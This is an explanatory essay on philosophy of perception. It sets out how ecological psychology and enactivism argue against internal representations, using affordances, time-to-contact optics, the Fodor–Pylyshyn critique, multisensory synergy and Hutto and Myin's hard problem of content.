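# Enactivism and direct perception: can behaviour be explained without internal representations?

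## What it would mean to explain behaviour without representations

Ecological psychology and enactivism are two schools of thought about how animals and people perceive and act. Both reject most cognitive scientists' assumption that an animal finds its way by forming inner states that stand in for the things around it. The American psychologist James Gibson developed the ecological approach in the 1960s and 1970s. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced enactivism in a 1991 book. Their opponents, the representationalists, think that perception requires such inner states, and that memory, planning and abstract thought certainly do.

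The disagreement extends to ordinary acts, such as stepping over a puddle. A representationalist explains the step roughly as follows. Light from the puddle forms a flat image on each retina. That image is ambiguous, because a small puddle nearby and a large one farther off can cast images of the same size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, psychologists who think of the mind as a computer conclude that the visual system must resolve the ambiguity by unconscious inference. It combines the size of the image with knowledge of the distance to work out the puddle's width. The brain then compares that width with stored information about the walker's stride, selects a longer step and sends commands to the legs.

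Gibson's followers begin with the fact that the walker is moving. Each step changes the pattern of light at the eye, in a way that depends on the layout of the surroundings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the edges of a square transform differently from those of a diamond as a person walks around the shape, so a moving observer doesn't need to work out which is which. If the same holds for puddles, the walker only has to pick up the relevant pattern and let it guide the legs. On both accounts the walker avoids the puddle, so watching people cross puddles will not show which account is right.

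### The basic terms

A representation, in this dispute, is an internal state that stands in for something else and guides behaviour by doing so. The walker's estimate of the puddle's width would be one, if there is such an estimate. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state, most likely a pattern of firing in some group of nerve cells. The content is what that pattern conveys about the world, perhaps that the water is 70 centimetres across. Only the content can be accurate or inaccurate. If the puddle is 90 centimetres across, the walker's estimate is wrong, but the firing, considered only as an electrical event, cannot be right or wrong. Representationalism is the view that processes using such states explain cognition, and its defenders must explain how a vehicle comes to have content.

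The other side's vocabulary includes "affordance", a noun Gibson coined in *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, for a possibility for action that the surroundings offer a particular animal. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but Gibson insists that an affordance must be measured relative to the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. Similarly, most adults can step over a 70-centimetre puddle, but no toddler can.

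*Direct Perception* (Michaels and Carello, 1981) defines direct perception as the detection of information, unaided by inference, memories or representations. Information here means structure already present in light, sound or touch that specifies something about the surroundings. Specification is a lawful one-to-one relation, so a given pattern of light occurs only where there is a particular layout. If two different puddles could produce exactly the same pattern, the walker would need something more than the pattern to tell them apart, and so would have to rely on inference.

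### Who denies representations, and how much they deny

Ecological psychologists deny, first of all, that perception involves representations. In a review of Gibson's claims, Mace lists first the claim that perceiving the environment is direct, with no images or representations to mediate it. Michaels and Carello hold that perceiving is a process in the system formed by the animal and its environment, not a process inside the animal.

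Enactivism started from biology. A living cell keeps producing its own parts and boundary, and must keep adjusting its exchanges with its surroundings or die. The founders of enactivism saw the roots of mind in this self-maintenance. By maintaining itself, an organism also determines what matters to it. In this sense, Varela, Thompson and Rosch (1991) hold in *The Embodied Mind* that cognition brings forth a world through action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* illustrates the idea with sugar. Sucrose has its chemistry whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only because bacteria and other organisms feed on it. These enactivists deny that minds collect information about a ready-made world and represent it. They say that an organism makes "meaning" for itself by staying alive, but they do not intend this meaning to be content in the sense above.

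The two schools differ somewhat on this point. Gibson wrote that "the environment does not depend on the organism for its existence", and to many enactivists, talk of picking up information suggests the ready-made world they reject. Philosophers on both sides have been trying to reconcile the two views for years.

The philosopher Alva Noë's sensorimotor enactivism is an account of perceptual experience. Someone who looks at a tomato receives light only from its near side, yet sees a solid, rounded thing. The usual explanation is that the brain supplies the rest as an inner image or model. Noë instead appeals to the perceiver's practical knowledge of how the look of the tomato would change if either of them moved. He calls perceivings "episodes of contact with the world", but he also writes that experience can represent how things are, and in 2021 he described the real task as rethinking what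 representation and content could be. His position is therefore the mildest of the enactivist ones. Critics have doubted for two decades whether practical knowledge can explain perceptual experience without itself being a kind of representation.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think all of this concedes too much. Their radical enactivism is about basic minds, which are minds, or parts of minds, that perceive and act without language-like thought. They argue that basic minds have no content, which rules out both the mediating knowledge Noë describes and meanings that organisms make for themselves. An animal can be directed at things around it, and respond to them in ways shaped by its history, without its inner states representing them as being a certain way. In their view, content arises only when people master shared practices of speaking and reasoning, so they do not deny that a person who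 says "that puddle is deep" has a contentful thought.

Anthony Chemero's radical embodied cognitive science combines Gibson's affordances with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how quantities change together over time. The equations describe brain, body and surroundings as one system, and Chemero holds that they can explain behaviour without mentioning representations. *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a blog post by ecological psychologists, identifies the radical part as the claim that the brain does not represent states of the world in any way. The post acknowledges that most of their colleagues find this ludicrous, rather like biology without genes. It replies that scientists introduced representations to make up for sensory stimulation they thought was poor, and that the stimulation may never have been poor.

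### Four claims that people run together

"No representations" can mean several things, and a person may accept one of them and reject the rest.

Explaining behaviour without representations may mean holding that perception needs no inner processing. Hardly anyone believes this if it implies that the brain does nothing. In *The Problem of Information Pickup*, an unpublished discussion sheet for a seminar at Cornell, Gibson (1975) treated it as agreed that perceiving is an activity. The open question was whether the neural inputs to a perceptual system arrive already organized, so that nothing has to impose organization on them. Ecological psychologists deny that perceivers elaborate the input by drawing on memory or inference to add what it lacks. Processing also doesn't automatically involve representation. Some philosophers think that there can be computation without representation and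 that enactivists could accept it, though Hutto and others have argued against this proposal.

A narrower claim is that behaviour needs no internal model, that is, no inner machinery that predicts how the body or the world will behave. On this view the walker uses online control, adjusting the movement from moment to moment to what the eyes and feet pick up, rather than running through the step in advance. But a walker with no predictive machinery might still have an inner state that stands in for the width of the puddle. Conversely, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who want to drop representation but keep predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its own input. Andy Clark, who is friendly to much of enactivism, cannot see how to do without inner models and representations.

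Hutto and Myin argue that covariation, or reliable correlation, is not enough for content, which can be accurate or mistaken. A tree's rings covary with its age, but they do not represent its age, so they cannot misrepresent it. Hutto and Myin say the same of nerve cells that respond reliably to edges or faces. The hard problem of content, as they call it, is to explain how content could arise from covariation by natural means. Their position is compatible with any amount of complex activity in the brain.

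Another claim, more about the science than the brain, is that talk of representation explains nothing. Someone could accept that certain states have content but think that electrical and chemical causes explain behaviour without it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports Frances Egan's deflationary view that content is only a gloss theorists put on the brain's computations, yet it counts this view among the defences of representation as an explanatory tool. Walmsley (2017) argues in *Please Explain* that if radical enactivists want to displace representationalism, they have to explain cognition some other way, and that they offer either a dynamical explanation or a historical one.

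Distinguishing these claims matters when assessing evidence. If people can catch a ball without predicting where it will land, that would be good evidence against an internal model in ball-catching, but it would not help settle whether the internal states involved have content.

### A yardstick for the evidence

Scientists use the word "representation" for quite different things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these uses by four questions about an internal state. Does it carry information? Is the information useful? Is it in a usable format? Does the system actually use it? The paper's running example is a rat in a maze. Suppose there is cheese at the end of either the left or the right arm, and an experimenter is recording from a group of cells in the rat's brain.

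The cells carry information about the cheese if their firing depends statistically on where the cheese is. Some pattern of firing must be more probable when the cheese is on one side than when it is on the other, and the difference must not be an accident of the sample. By this standard, even a person's heart rate represents excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Baker and colleagues remark that writers who resist talk of neural representation typically don't object to a notion this weak. Those writers can accept that brain and world are correlated.

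The information is useful if it bears on what the rat is doing. Other cells may track the texture of the maze walls. Texture normally doesn't matter to a rat heading for the cheese, but it may be exactly what matters to a rat looking for somewhere to climb out. Usefulness therefore depends on the task, and the experimenter describes the task.

Format is about whether the rest of the brain could get at the information. A common test is linear decoding. The experimenter multiplies the firing rate of each cell by a fixed weight and adds up the results,

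w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

and checks whether the sum falls above a threshold when the cheese is on the left and below it when the cheese is on the right. If some set of weights manages this, then a single further stage of nerve cells could plausibly do the same. The retina shows how a state can fail here. Its output contains information about which object is in view, but so tangled up that many more stages of processing have to follow before a simple sum could extract it. Usability is also relative to a user, much as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key.

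A state can meet all these conditions and still have no effect on behaviour. The cheese's location may be easy to decode from cells that have no influence on where the rat goes. To show that the rat uses the state, the experimenter normally has to intervene, either by silencing the cells to see whether the rat's behaviour changes, or by driving them into the pattern that goes with cheese on the right to see whether the rat turns right. In experiments where monkeys judged which way a field of dots was drifting, interventions on the brain's motion area, MT, changed the monkeys' decisions. Such experiments are hard to do cleanly, because stimulating or silencing tissue tends to affect whole regions at once.

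Baker and colleagues do not rank these notions and think each has a place in research. In the dispute with the enactivists, however, evidence of use matters much more than evidence of correlation. But evidence of use does not settle what is being represented. Biologists have known for decades that cells in a frog's brain respond to small, dark, moving spots and set off the strike at prey, but they still argue over whether the cells represent "frog food" or "small moving objects".

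Philosophers usually also require that a representation can be wrong. Correlation alone cannot meet this requirement. Baker and colleagues give the example of people who see faces in electrical outlets. If some brain area responds in the same way to faces and outlets, then judged by correlation it represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong. Its response to an outlet is an error only if its function is to detect other people, and someone has to specify that function. Error can also be identified by how a representation is actually used. When a hand closes on thin air, some state in the brain presumably had the effect it would have had if an object were there.

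Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese from the left arm to the right while the rat is out of the maze. When the rat returns, the cells fire in the old pattern and it runs left. A representationalist would naturally say that the rat's brain falsely represented the cheese as being on the left. Someone who looks only at correlations can say instead that the pattern tracked where the cheese used to be, in which case nothing was false. A radical enactivist can accept every causal fact, including that the cells sent the rat left, and still deny that anything in its head was untrue. On this account, the run failed as a key fails when it does not fit a lock, without misdescribing anything. The rat ran left because of its history of runs that ended in cheese.

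That answer is reasonable for a rat repeating a familiar route. It is harder to defend when the rat takes a route it has never run, or when a person thinks about cheese that does not exist. Philosophers call tasks "representation-hungry" when they concern things that are absent, merely possible or abstract. To win the argument about the rat on its familiar route, the representationalist has to show that the content "cheese on the left" explains something about the run that the rat's history and the firing of its cells do not.

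## Arguments for and against direct perception

### Gibson's argument

Gibson's case for direct perception begins with the light in a place before it reaches an eye. Sunlight scatters off the ground, walls and other surfaces until it reaches every point in the air from all directions. Dark soil reflects less light than pale stone, so the light at any point is brighter from some directions than from others, in a pattern that depends on how the nearby surfaces are arranged. Braund (2008), in *The Structures of Perception*, contrasts Gibson's view with that of Descartes, who thought that light carries no information for perception and that the mind supplies the meaning by inference.

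Michaels and Carello trace much of the traditional theory of perception to the habit of treating the eye as a camera that takes snapshots. A single photograph of a moving car does not show whether the car is going forwards or backwards. To tell, the viewer needs two photographs and must know which came first, so a theory that starts from snapshots needs a memory to hold the first one until the second arrives. Gibson thought that an animal, which is usually moving itself, receives a continuous flow of light rather than snapshots that have to be joined up. This flow changes in one way when a car approaches and in another when the animal turns its head.

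Some relations stay constant within this flow. Suppose a person whose eyes are 1.6 metres above flat ground looks at a post 3.2 metres tall. The horizon crosses the post halfway up. As the person walks towards the post, its image grows, but the horizon still crosses the post at its midpoint. The same is true of any post twice the person's eye height. Gibson called such relations invariants. He held that laws of "ecological optics" connect them to the layout of surfaces, so that the light specifies the layout.

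The post example also illustrates how light could specify an affordance. The horizon gives the post's height as a multiple of the observer's eye height, which is more useful than metres for judging whether they can climb it. Experiments with stairs and gaps have tested whether people use such body-scaled measures. Gibson suggested more generally that the composition and layout of surfaces may constitute what they afford. If so, anyone who perceives the surfaces also perceives the affordances.

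Gibson thought of the organ of sight as a whole system of two eyes in a head that turns on a body that walks around, rather than as the retina. Practice makes this system sensitive to subtler patterns. If a pattern occurs only where there is a climbable step, and the system responds to that pattern, the perceiver does not need to infer anything.

The argument for direct perception depends on two premises, both of which critics have attacked. The first is that stimulation specifies the things animals need to perceive, and the second is that responding to a specifying pattern does not itself involve inference.

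### Time to contact

The best-known example of a useful pattern comes from the psychologist David Lee, who in 1976 worked out how a driver could tell when a collision is due. An object of width S at distance Z takes up an angle of roughly S/Z at the eye, as long as the angle is small. If the object approaches at a constant speed v, that angle grows at the rate Sv/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

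(S/Z) ÷ (Sv/Z²) = Z/v,

which is the time left before contact. The width has cancelled out.

A car 1.8 metres wide that is 30 metres away and closing at 15 metres per second takes up 0.06 radians at the eye, and this angle is growing by 0.03 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives 2 seconds, the time the car will take to arrive. If the same car were 60 metres away and closing at 30 metres per second, the figures would be 0.03 and 0.015, and the ratio would again be 2 seconds. On the traditional account, a driver estimates the car's distance and speed and divides the first by the second. On Lee's account, the driver needs neither estimate, because the ratio is available in the light reaching the eye.

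The ratio of an object's image size to the rate at which the image grows gives the exact time to contact only if the object comes straight at the eye, at constant speed, without changing size. A falling ball speeds up, so it lands sooner than the ratio indicates. Experiments on whether people use the ratio have had mixed results. In 1991 Geert Savelsbergh and colleagues had people catch a ball that deflated as it approached. The shrinking slows the growth of the ball's image, which makes the ratio too large. The catchers closed their hands later, but by less than the ratio alone predicts. Patricia DeLucia found that people watching simulated approaches often expect a large, distant object to reach them before a small, near one that is due first. The ratio seems to be one of several cues people use. In pigeons, though, some brain cells begin firing at a fixed time before an approaching object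 would hit, whatever its size or speed.

### Whether vision has steps

Many stages separate the light from a cell in a pigeon's brain, and objections to the word "direct" often start from this fact. In *Against Direct Perception*, Ullman (1980) examined Gibson's theory from the representationalist side. His test for directness is whether a process breaks down into meaningful intermediate steps. In arithmetic, for example, a child who has memorised that 7 plus 8 is 15 goes straight from question to answer. If the same child adds 47 and 38 on paper, they have to write down a 5 and carry a 1, and no one could explain their typical mistakes without mentioning the carrying. Ullman holds that vision, like the sum on paper, has meaningful intermediate steps.

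The perception of shape from movement is a good test case because Gibson's claim that stimulation is rich in information holds up well here. Three views of four points on a rigid object are generally enough to determine the object's shape, apart from a mirror reversal. To use this information, however, the visual system apparently has to match each point in one view with the same point in the next, and that looks like an intermediate step.

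Supporters of direct perception can accept all this. Some grant that the processing may be very complex and deny only that it is psychological. They compare it to digestion, which also has many steps but involves no reasoning. They add that "direct" was meant to describe what animals perceive, not how the processing works. In their view, animals perceive the ground itself rather than an inner picture from which they must work out what the ground is like.

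This reply works against the claim that steps of any kind refute Gibson, but it is less convincing when a particular step explains a particular mistake. Suppose a wagon wheel in a film has twelve spokes, 30 degrees apart, and turns 25 degrees between frames. Viewers see it turning slowly backwards. If the visual system matches each spoke to the nearest one in the next frame, it will find a match 5 degrees back, which would explain both the direction and the speed of the illusion. A Gibsonian can object that film is a series of snapshots, whereas natural light reaches the eye continuously. But people watch films with the same eyes they use everywhere else, so the matching probably happens outside the cinema too.

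### From the light to the world

The most influential attack came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), they complain that "pickup" explains nothing until someone says what can be picked up. All shoes, and only shoes, have the property of being a shoe, so a Gibsonian could say that people recognise shoes by picking up that property. By the same reasoning, the art historian Bernard Berenson recognised genuine Leonardos by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. Fodor and Pylyshyn say Gibson needs a rule that excludes such explanations, though they don't suggest he believed them, and they search his last book for one.

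"How Direct Is Visual Perception?" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1981) argues that Gibson's account is trivial unless he limits which properties animals can pick up directly. Without a limit, he could explain how people recognise a shoe or a Leonardo by saying that they pick up the property of being a shoe or being a Leonardo. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider several limits and find none that works. Gibson might say that animals pick up only "ecological" properties, but then he needs a definition of "ecological" that means more than "perceptible by animals like us". He might include only properties that figure in laws about light, but this would exclude affordances such as edibility, because being edible has no consistent effect on light. Or he might say that animals pick up whatever their perceptual systems respond to. But he also holds that these systems become more discriminating with practice, so this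 limit would not exclude being a shoe or being a Leonardo.

Fodor and Pylyshyn then propose their own rule, that only properties of the light can be picked up. They support it with cases in which an object and its light are separated. A hologram produces the light of an object without the object, and people see an object. Switching off the lamp leaves an object without its light, and people see nothing. Perception follows the light in both cases. The frequency of light can set off a receptor in the eye, but the fact that this frequency usually goes with a certain colour of surface cannot, because correlations do not act on receptors. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that to get from the light to the surface, a perceiver must represent the correlation and use it as a premise. They thought inference was the only proposal anyone had for this step.

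They concede that their own side has a similar problem. Inferences need premises, so on every theory something must enter the mind without being inferred. In the standard account, this happens through transducers, which turn a property of the stimulus into a nerve signal. But a whole person who reliably picks out shoes would count as a transducer for shoes unless that term is restricted too.

The argument that perception requires inference is weakest in its claim that only inference could link the light reaching an animal's eyes to the world around it. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and breaks a circuit. The device depends on a correlation between bending and temperature, but nothing in it represents the correlation or reasons from it. Natural selection or simple learning could presumably build animals that exploit correlations in the same way. Perception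 therefore doesn't have to involve inference, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does in people and other animals.

### Ecological laws

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw and other followers of Gibson answered Fodor and Pylyshyn at length, arguing in part that the two sides mean different things by perception. Fodor and Pylyshyn are interested in how someone comes to believe that the masked man is the Lone Ranger. The Gibsonians want to explain how someone keeps their balance while writing at a desk or runs over rough ground, and perception of that kind ends in an adjustment of the body rather than a judgement. They accept that people infer who painted a picture. They also point out that "shoe" names an object with several affordances, such as being wearable and throwable, rather than an affordance itself.

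Norman (2002) related this difference to the two visual systems that neuroscientists distinguish in the brain. The dorsal system mainly guides movement, and the ventral system mainly serves recognition and conscious sight. Norman proposed that ecological psychologists had been describing the work of the dorsal system and their opponents that of the ventral one. He therefore wanted to define perception broadly enough to include unconscious effects of stimulation on behaviour. His proposal would considerably narrow Gibson's theory, which Gibson offered as an account of all perception.

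Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed that if there were laws about affordances, animals could detect affordances directly. In the main part of the Gibsonian reply, Turvey, Shaw and their colleagues set out to show that such laws are possible. They drew on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who argued that a law connects properties rather than classes of things. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If people mined only diamonds from a rock called kimberlite, everything mined from kimberlite would also have that index, but this would not be a law, because coming from kimberlite does not affect how something bends light.

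The Gibsonians apply the idea to the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs the nearest plant stem when the tide comes in. Stems and other snails both block its path, but only stems are useful for climbing. It is hard to see how the light from stems could specify "climbable" if we think in terms of classes, because that light is just some of the light from obstacles. If we think in terms of properties instead, two laws can together connect an optical pattern to the affordance. The first links the pattern to an opaque, upright surface of at least a certain height and within a certain range of widths. The second links such a surface to being climbable for an animal of the snail's size and build. A snail sensitive to the pattern therefore doesn't need to reason about stems.

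Defenders of direct perception also ask their critics to explain where the concepts used in inference come from. To infer that a stem is climbable, a snail would need a concept of the climbable and a hypothesis about how climbable things look. If it inferred these, it must already have had other concepts and hypotheses to infer them from, and the same question arises about those. The question is a fair one to ask about a snail. A representationalist can answer that evolution supplied the starting concepts, but evolution could just as well have supplied a mechanism that needs no concepts.

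The chain of laws also has a weakness in its first link. A strip of dark card standing in the mud would send the snail much the same light as a stem, but the card would collapse when the tide arrived. So the optical pattern goes with climbable surfaces only in normal salt marsh conditions. The Gibsonians accept this, but say that laws apply only where the relevant conditions hold, and that theirs hold within an animal's niche. Still, a regularity that a piece of card can break looks very like the correlations Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed.

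### Illusions and patterns that mislead

Illusions, such as the one a dark card in a marsh would create for snails, are the oldest objection to direct perception. Suppose someone sees a poisonous mushroom as edible. If people can directly perceive only what is really so, Fodor and Pylyshyn ask what kind of perception this was. If direct perception can be mistaken, they ask what goes wrong in it. They themselves explain the mistake as a bad inference from the mushroom's appearance. They also consider illusions important because they show which features of the light a perceiver relies on. Gibson himself cited experiments in which a simulated flow of light made people feel that they were moving.

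Gibsonians often explain perceptual error as a failure to pick up information. On this account, a bird hits a window because it missed the information that there was glass. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a person may receive the same light and see the window, because people know about windows and birds do not. Turvey and Shaw made the bolder proposal to stop describing perception as right or wrong at all, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called "suicidal".

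Gibsonians have a sensible account of some apparent illusions. A straight stick standing in water looks bent because water bends the light, and a stick that looked the same in and out of the water would be hiding a real difference. Lee and J. R. Lishman built a room whose walls and ceiling move. If a person walks forwards at 1 metre per second while the walls and ceiling slide forwards at 1.5, the light flows past as it would for someone backing through an ordinary room. People in this situation report moving backwards. According to the Gibsonians, they are perceiving their movement relative to the surroundings, as the light specifies it, rather than reasoning badly.

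Sharks are a harder case for direct perception. They find flatfish buried in sand by the weak electric field the fish give off. When the researcher Adrianus Kalmijn buried electrodes that produced a similar field, sharks dug at them persistently and left only when no fish turned up. Gibsonians say the sharks made no mistake, because a hungry shark would be wrong to ignore such a field. Favela and Chemero (2016) make the related argument that the supposed problem of illusion dissolves when we attend to how creatures engage with affordances.

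Digging was the shark's best policy, but a good policy can still fail, and the shark gives up when it finds nothing. A Gibsonian can say of the shark what a radical enactivist says of the rat in the maze, that the action failed but nothing in the animal was false. The Gibsonian must then accept that the field does not specify food in the strict sense, because in this case the field was present without a fish.

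Rob Withagen and Anthony Chemero accept that consequence. They argue that evolution favours patterns that are reliable enough where an animal lives, and that there is no reason to expect perfect ones. People also rely on imperfect patterns even when better ones are available. When two balls collide, the ratio of their changes in velocity specifies which is heavier. David Jacobs, Claire Michaels and Sverker Runeson found that beginners often use something less reliable, and that many switch to more useful patterns once they get feedback. For Withagen and Chemero, an animal that responds to an imperfect pattern without inference still perceives directly. In *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient*, de Llanza Varona and Martínez (2024) adopt Chemero's looser notion of information and note that strict specification is the special case in which the pattern makes the probability of an affordance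 either 0 or 1.

The looser notion fits animals much better and easily accounts for error, but it removes the guarantee in Gibson's argument that nothing is left to infer. If a pattern goes with food nine times in ten, the stimulation doesn't fully settle whether food is present, and an animal that acts on the pattern alone will be wrong one time in ten. To do better, it must use something else, perhaps a memory, a second look or another sense. A Gibsonian will want to avoid appealing to memory, and combining senses, though it seems harmless, raises its own difficulty.

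### When two senses have to work together

de Llanza Varona and Martínez take the direct perception of affordances to mean that each sense picks out whatever information it can about the affordance and passes that on. They show that if two senses carry the information only jointly, this policy throws it away. Their simplest illustration is the logical function "exclusive or", or XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It works equally well with nuts. Suppose dark and pale nuts are equally common, half of each kind rattle when shaken, and a nut is edible in the following cases.

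| Colour | Sound | Edible? |
|---|---|---|
| pale | silent | no |
| pale | rattles | yes |
| dark | silent | yes |
| dark | rattles | no |

Information theory measures what one thing reveals about another by how much it reduces uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y at the start, and H(Y|X) is what remains once X is known. A nut picked at random is as likely to be edible as not, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing its colour does not help, since half the dark nuts are edible and so are half the pale ones. Colour therefore carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about edibility, and an eye that passed on only what colour alone reveals about edibility would pass on nothing. By the same reasoning, sound also carries 0 bits. An animal that both sees and hears the nut knows for certain whether it is edible, so colour and sound together carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Information that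 exists only in the combination is called synergy.

A slightly larger model shows what happens when the senses have limited capacity, as real nerves do. There are four colours and four levels of loudness, and each combination has a value for the animal:

| | Loudness 1 | Loudness 2 | Loudness 3 | Loudness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
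| Colour 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each sense can send only one of two signals, so it has to sort its four states into two groups. A "direct" eye groups colours by their average value. Colours 2 and 3 average 0.75 and colours 1 and 4 average 0.5, so the eye sends one signal for the first pair and the other for the second. The ear does the same. A later stage receives both signals and estimates the average value of the combinations that could have produced them. The estimate is 1 for the four cells in the middle of the table and 0.5 everywhere else, with a mean squared error of 0.44.

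Alternatively, the eye could signal only whether the colour is one of the first two or the last two. This signal alone doesn't help estimate value, because both groups average 0.625. But if the ear signals loudness in the same way, a later stage can estimate the value as 0 when the two signals match and 1.25 when they differ, which reduces the error to 0.09. With the same capacity, the animal does far better if its senses signal colour and loudness and a later stage works out the affordance.

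De Llanza Varona and Martínez admit that they built this example to make their point. They then tested the two strategies on small photographs of people, treating a pixel's row as one sense, its column as the other and its brightness as the affordance. The indirect strategy again gave smaller errors. The patterns in photographs are more natural than those in a made-up table, but a pixel's row and column are not senses like sight and hearing. As evidence that animals face such problems, they cite wood-boring insects that combine sight and smell to choose a tree, and rats that judge the orientation of a grating better by sight and touch together than by either alone.

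Gibsonians can reply with an argument that Thomas Stoffregen and Benoît Bardy made in 2001, before this objection was raised. They argued that light, sound and other kinds of energy together form one "global array", with patterns that extend across them, and that animals do not perceive through separate senses whose outputs then need combining. In the nut example, "dark and silent, or pale and rattling" is such a pattern, and it carries the full bit. A perceiver attuned to the global array would pick up that pattern as a whole, so there would be no need to ask what the eye should pass on.

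This correctly describes where the information is, and the XOR table could illustrate it. But as an account of how an animal gets the information, it conflicts with anatomy. As de Llanza Varona and Martínez point out, the eye and the ear are not in contact with each other. Each sends its signals along its own nerve, probably with some loss, and the signals can meet only afterwards. Something in the brain therefore has to combine a signal that depends on the light with one that depends on the sound, even if the array is called global.

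How much this result weakens Gibson's position depends on what he has to deny. It counts against the view that each sense filters for affordances separately, which Gibson did not hold, since he described perceptual systems that overlap and work together. It also counts against the view that no processing is needed once the information is in the environment. De Llanza Varona and Martínez ask for only "a modicum of computation", and they regard representational and ecological explanations as largely compatible. The later stage in their model could be a table with four entries, one for each pair of signals, which a handful of nerve cells could implement without anything resembling a premise or a conclusion.

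Time to contact raises the same issue within a single sense. Neither the optical size of an approaching car nor its rate of expansion is enough to determine when it will arrive, so the driver needs both. A Gibsonian regards their ratio as a single pattern. The pigeon's brain cells do respond to something like this ratio, but only because other cells send them signals from different parts of the retina at different moments. Those earlier signals carry information about size and expansion, just as the eye's signal in the model carries information about colour. They might represent size and expansion, as a representationalist would say, or they might only be causes of a well-timed swerve. Measuring the information in bits will not decide between these views, since tree rings carry information too.

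## The argument that basic minds have no content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin argue that most of what goes on in minds is like tree rings, which vary reliably with a tree's age but cannot be true or false.

The argument has six steps:

1. A state has content only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. Science can find covariation between an animal's inner states and its surroundings.
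3. Covariation alone is not content, because it is neither true nor false.
4. So anyone who says that basic minds have content must explain by natural means how it arises.
5. No one has managed to do this.
6. So we should stop positing content in basic minds.

The demand in step 4 is what Hutto and Myin call the hard problem of content, after the hard problem of consciousness. As Neumann (2023) reports in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, they require an answer to appeal only to things that are "wholly nonmagical in character". This requirement is called the "Muggle constraint", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

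Their critics mostly accept step 3. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, rejects their conclusion but agrees that covariation is the wrong kind of relation. Covariation runs both ways, so if a tree's rings covary with its age, its age covaries with its rings. Representation doesn't have to run both ways, since a portrait represents its sitter but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. A relation also needs two existing things, whereas a person can think there is a fire when there isn't one.

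In a review of Hutto and Myin's book, Roberts (2013) describes the dilemma they set for anyone who objects that the world is full of information and the senses only have to collect it. If information is just covariation, it is not content. If it is something more, content must be a basic feature of nature that nothing else explains, as some philosophers believe consciousness is. Few people who want a scientific account of the mind would choose the second option.

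The weakest step is the one from 5 to 6. Biologists worked with genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of, and they were right to do so. Miłkowski makes a similar point about measurement, which experimenters can rely on without first explaining what it is. To reach their conclusion, Hutto and Myin also need to show that content adds nothing to explanations of what basic minds do.

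### The frog and the pellet

The cells that make a frog snap at flies also make it snap at a pellet rolling past. As with the faces and electrical outlets, if covariation alone determined content, the content of these cells would be "fly or pellet", and the frog would never be wrong.

Teleosemantics avoids this result by making a state's content depend on what natural selection or learning shaped it to do. Mann and Pain (2021) defend the philosopher Ruth Millikan's version in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. Millikan starts with functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. A function isn't enough for content, since blood has a function but no content, so Millikan adds a sender and a receiver that evolved to work together. The frog's visual system sends a signal, and the mechanism that controls the tongue responds to it. This arrangement spread because it fed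 the frog's ancestors, which it did only when there was food in front of them. The signal's content is therefore roughly "food there", so the signal is false when a pellet sets it off.

Hutto and Myin accept nearly all of this account of the frog. They agree that the signal has reliable causes and effects, and that selection favoured it for having them. In *Evolving Enactivism*, a series of blog posts about their 2017 book, they call teleosemantics the best theory of its kind, but they deny that the process it describes produces content.

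One of Hutto and Myin's reasons is that biology gives no grounds for choosing between descriptions of what an animal responds to. The flies in a frog's pond are small, dark, moving and nutritious. Selection favoured snapping at flies, but it equally favoured snapping at small dark things and snapping at food, because these were all the same snaps. Yet when the frog snaps at a pellet, "there is a small dark thing" is true and "there is food" is false.

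Another reason is that content fixed by evolutionary history cannot cause a frog's tongue to move now. If a laboratory could build an exact copy of a frog from scratch, the copy would snap just as the original does, though it had no ancestors. The frog's wiring explains how the snapping mechanism works, even if history can explain why frogs have it. Hutto and Myin also regard a snap at a pellet as a failure that doesn't involve representing anything falsely, much like the rat's run to the wrong arm of the maze.

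They replace content with "Ur-intentionality", which means being directed at something without representing it as anything. The frog's response targets flies because catching flies kept the mechanism in existence, but the frog does not take its target to be a fly, or food, or anything else. They call the resulting theory "teleosemiotics", which is teleosemantics without the claim about meaning. They insist that it does not reduce animals to stimulus and response. Living things adapt flexibly, and a fly may look a certain way to a frog even though the look isn't true or false.

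Mann and Pain reply that Hutto and Myin conflate two requirements. Content must be capable of being true or false, and teleosemantics accounts for that. Hutto and Myin also require content to present its object in a particular way, as when someone believes that Mark Twain was funny but not that Samuel Clemens was. Millikan thinks content need not meet this second requirement, even in people.

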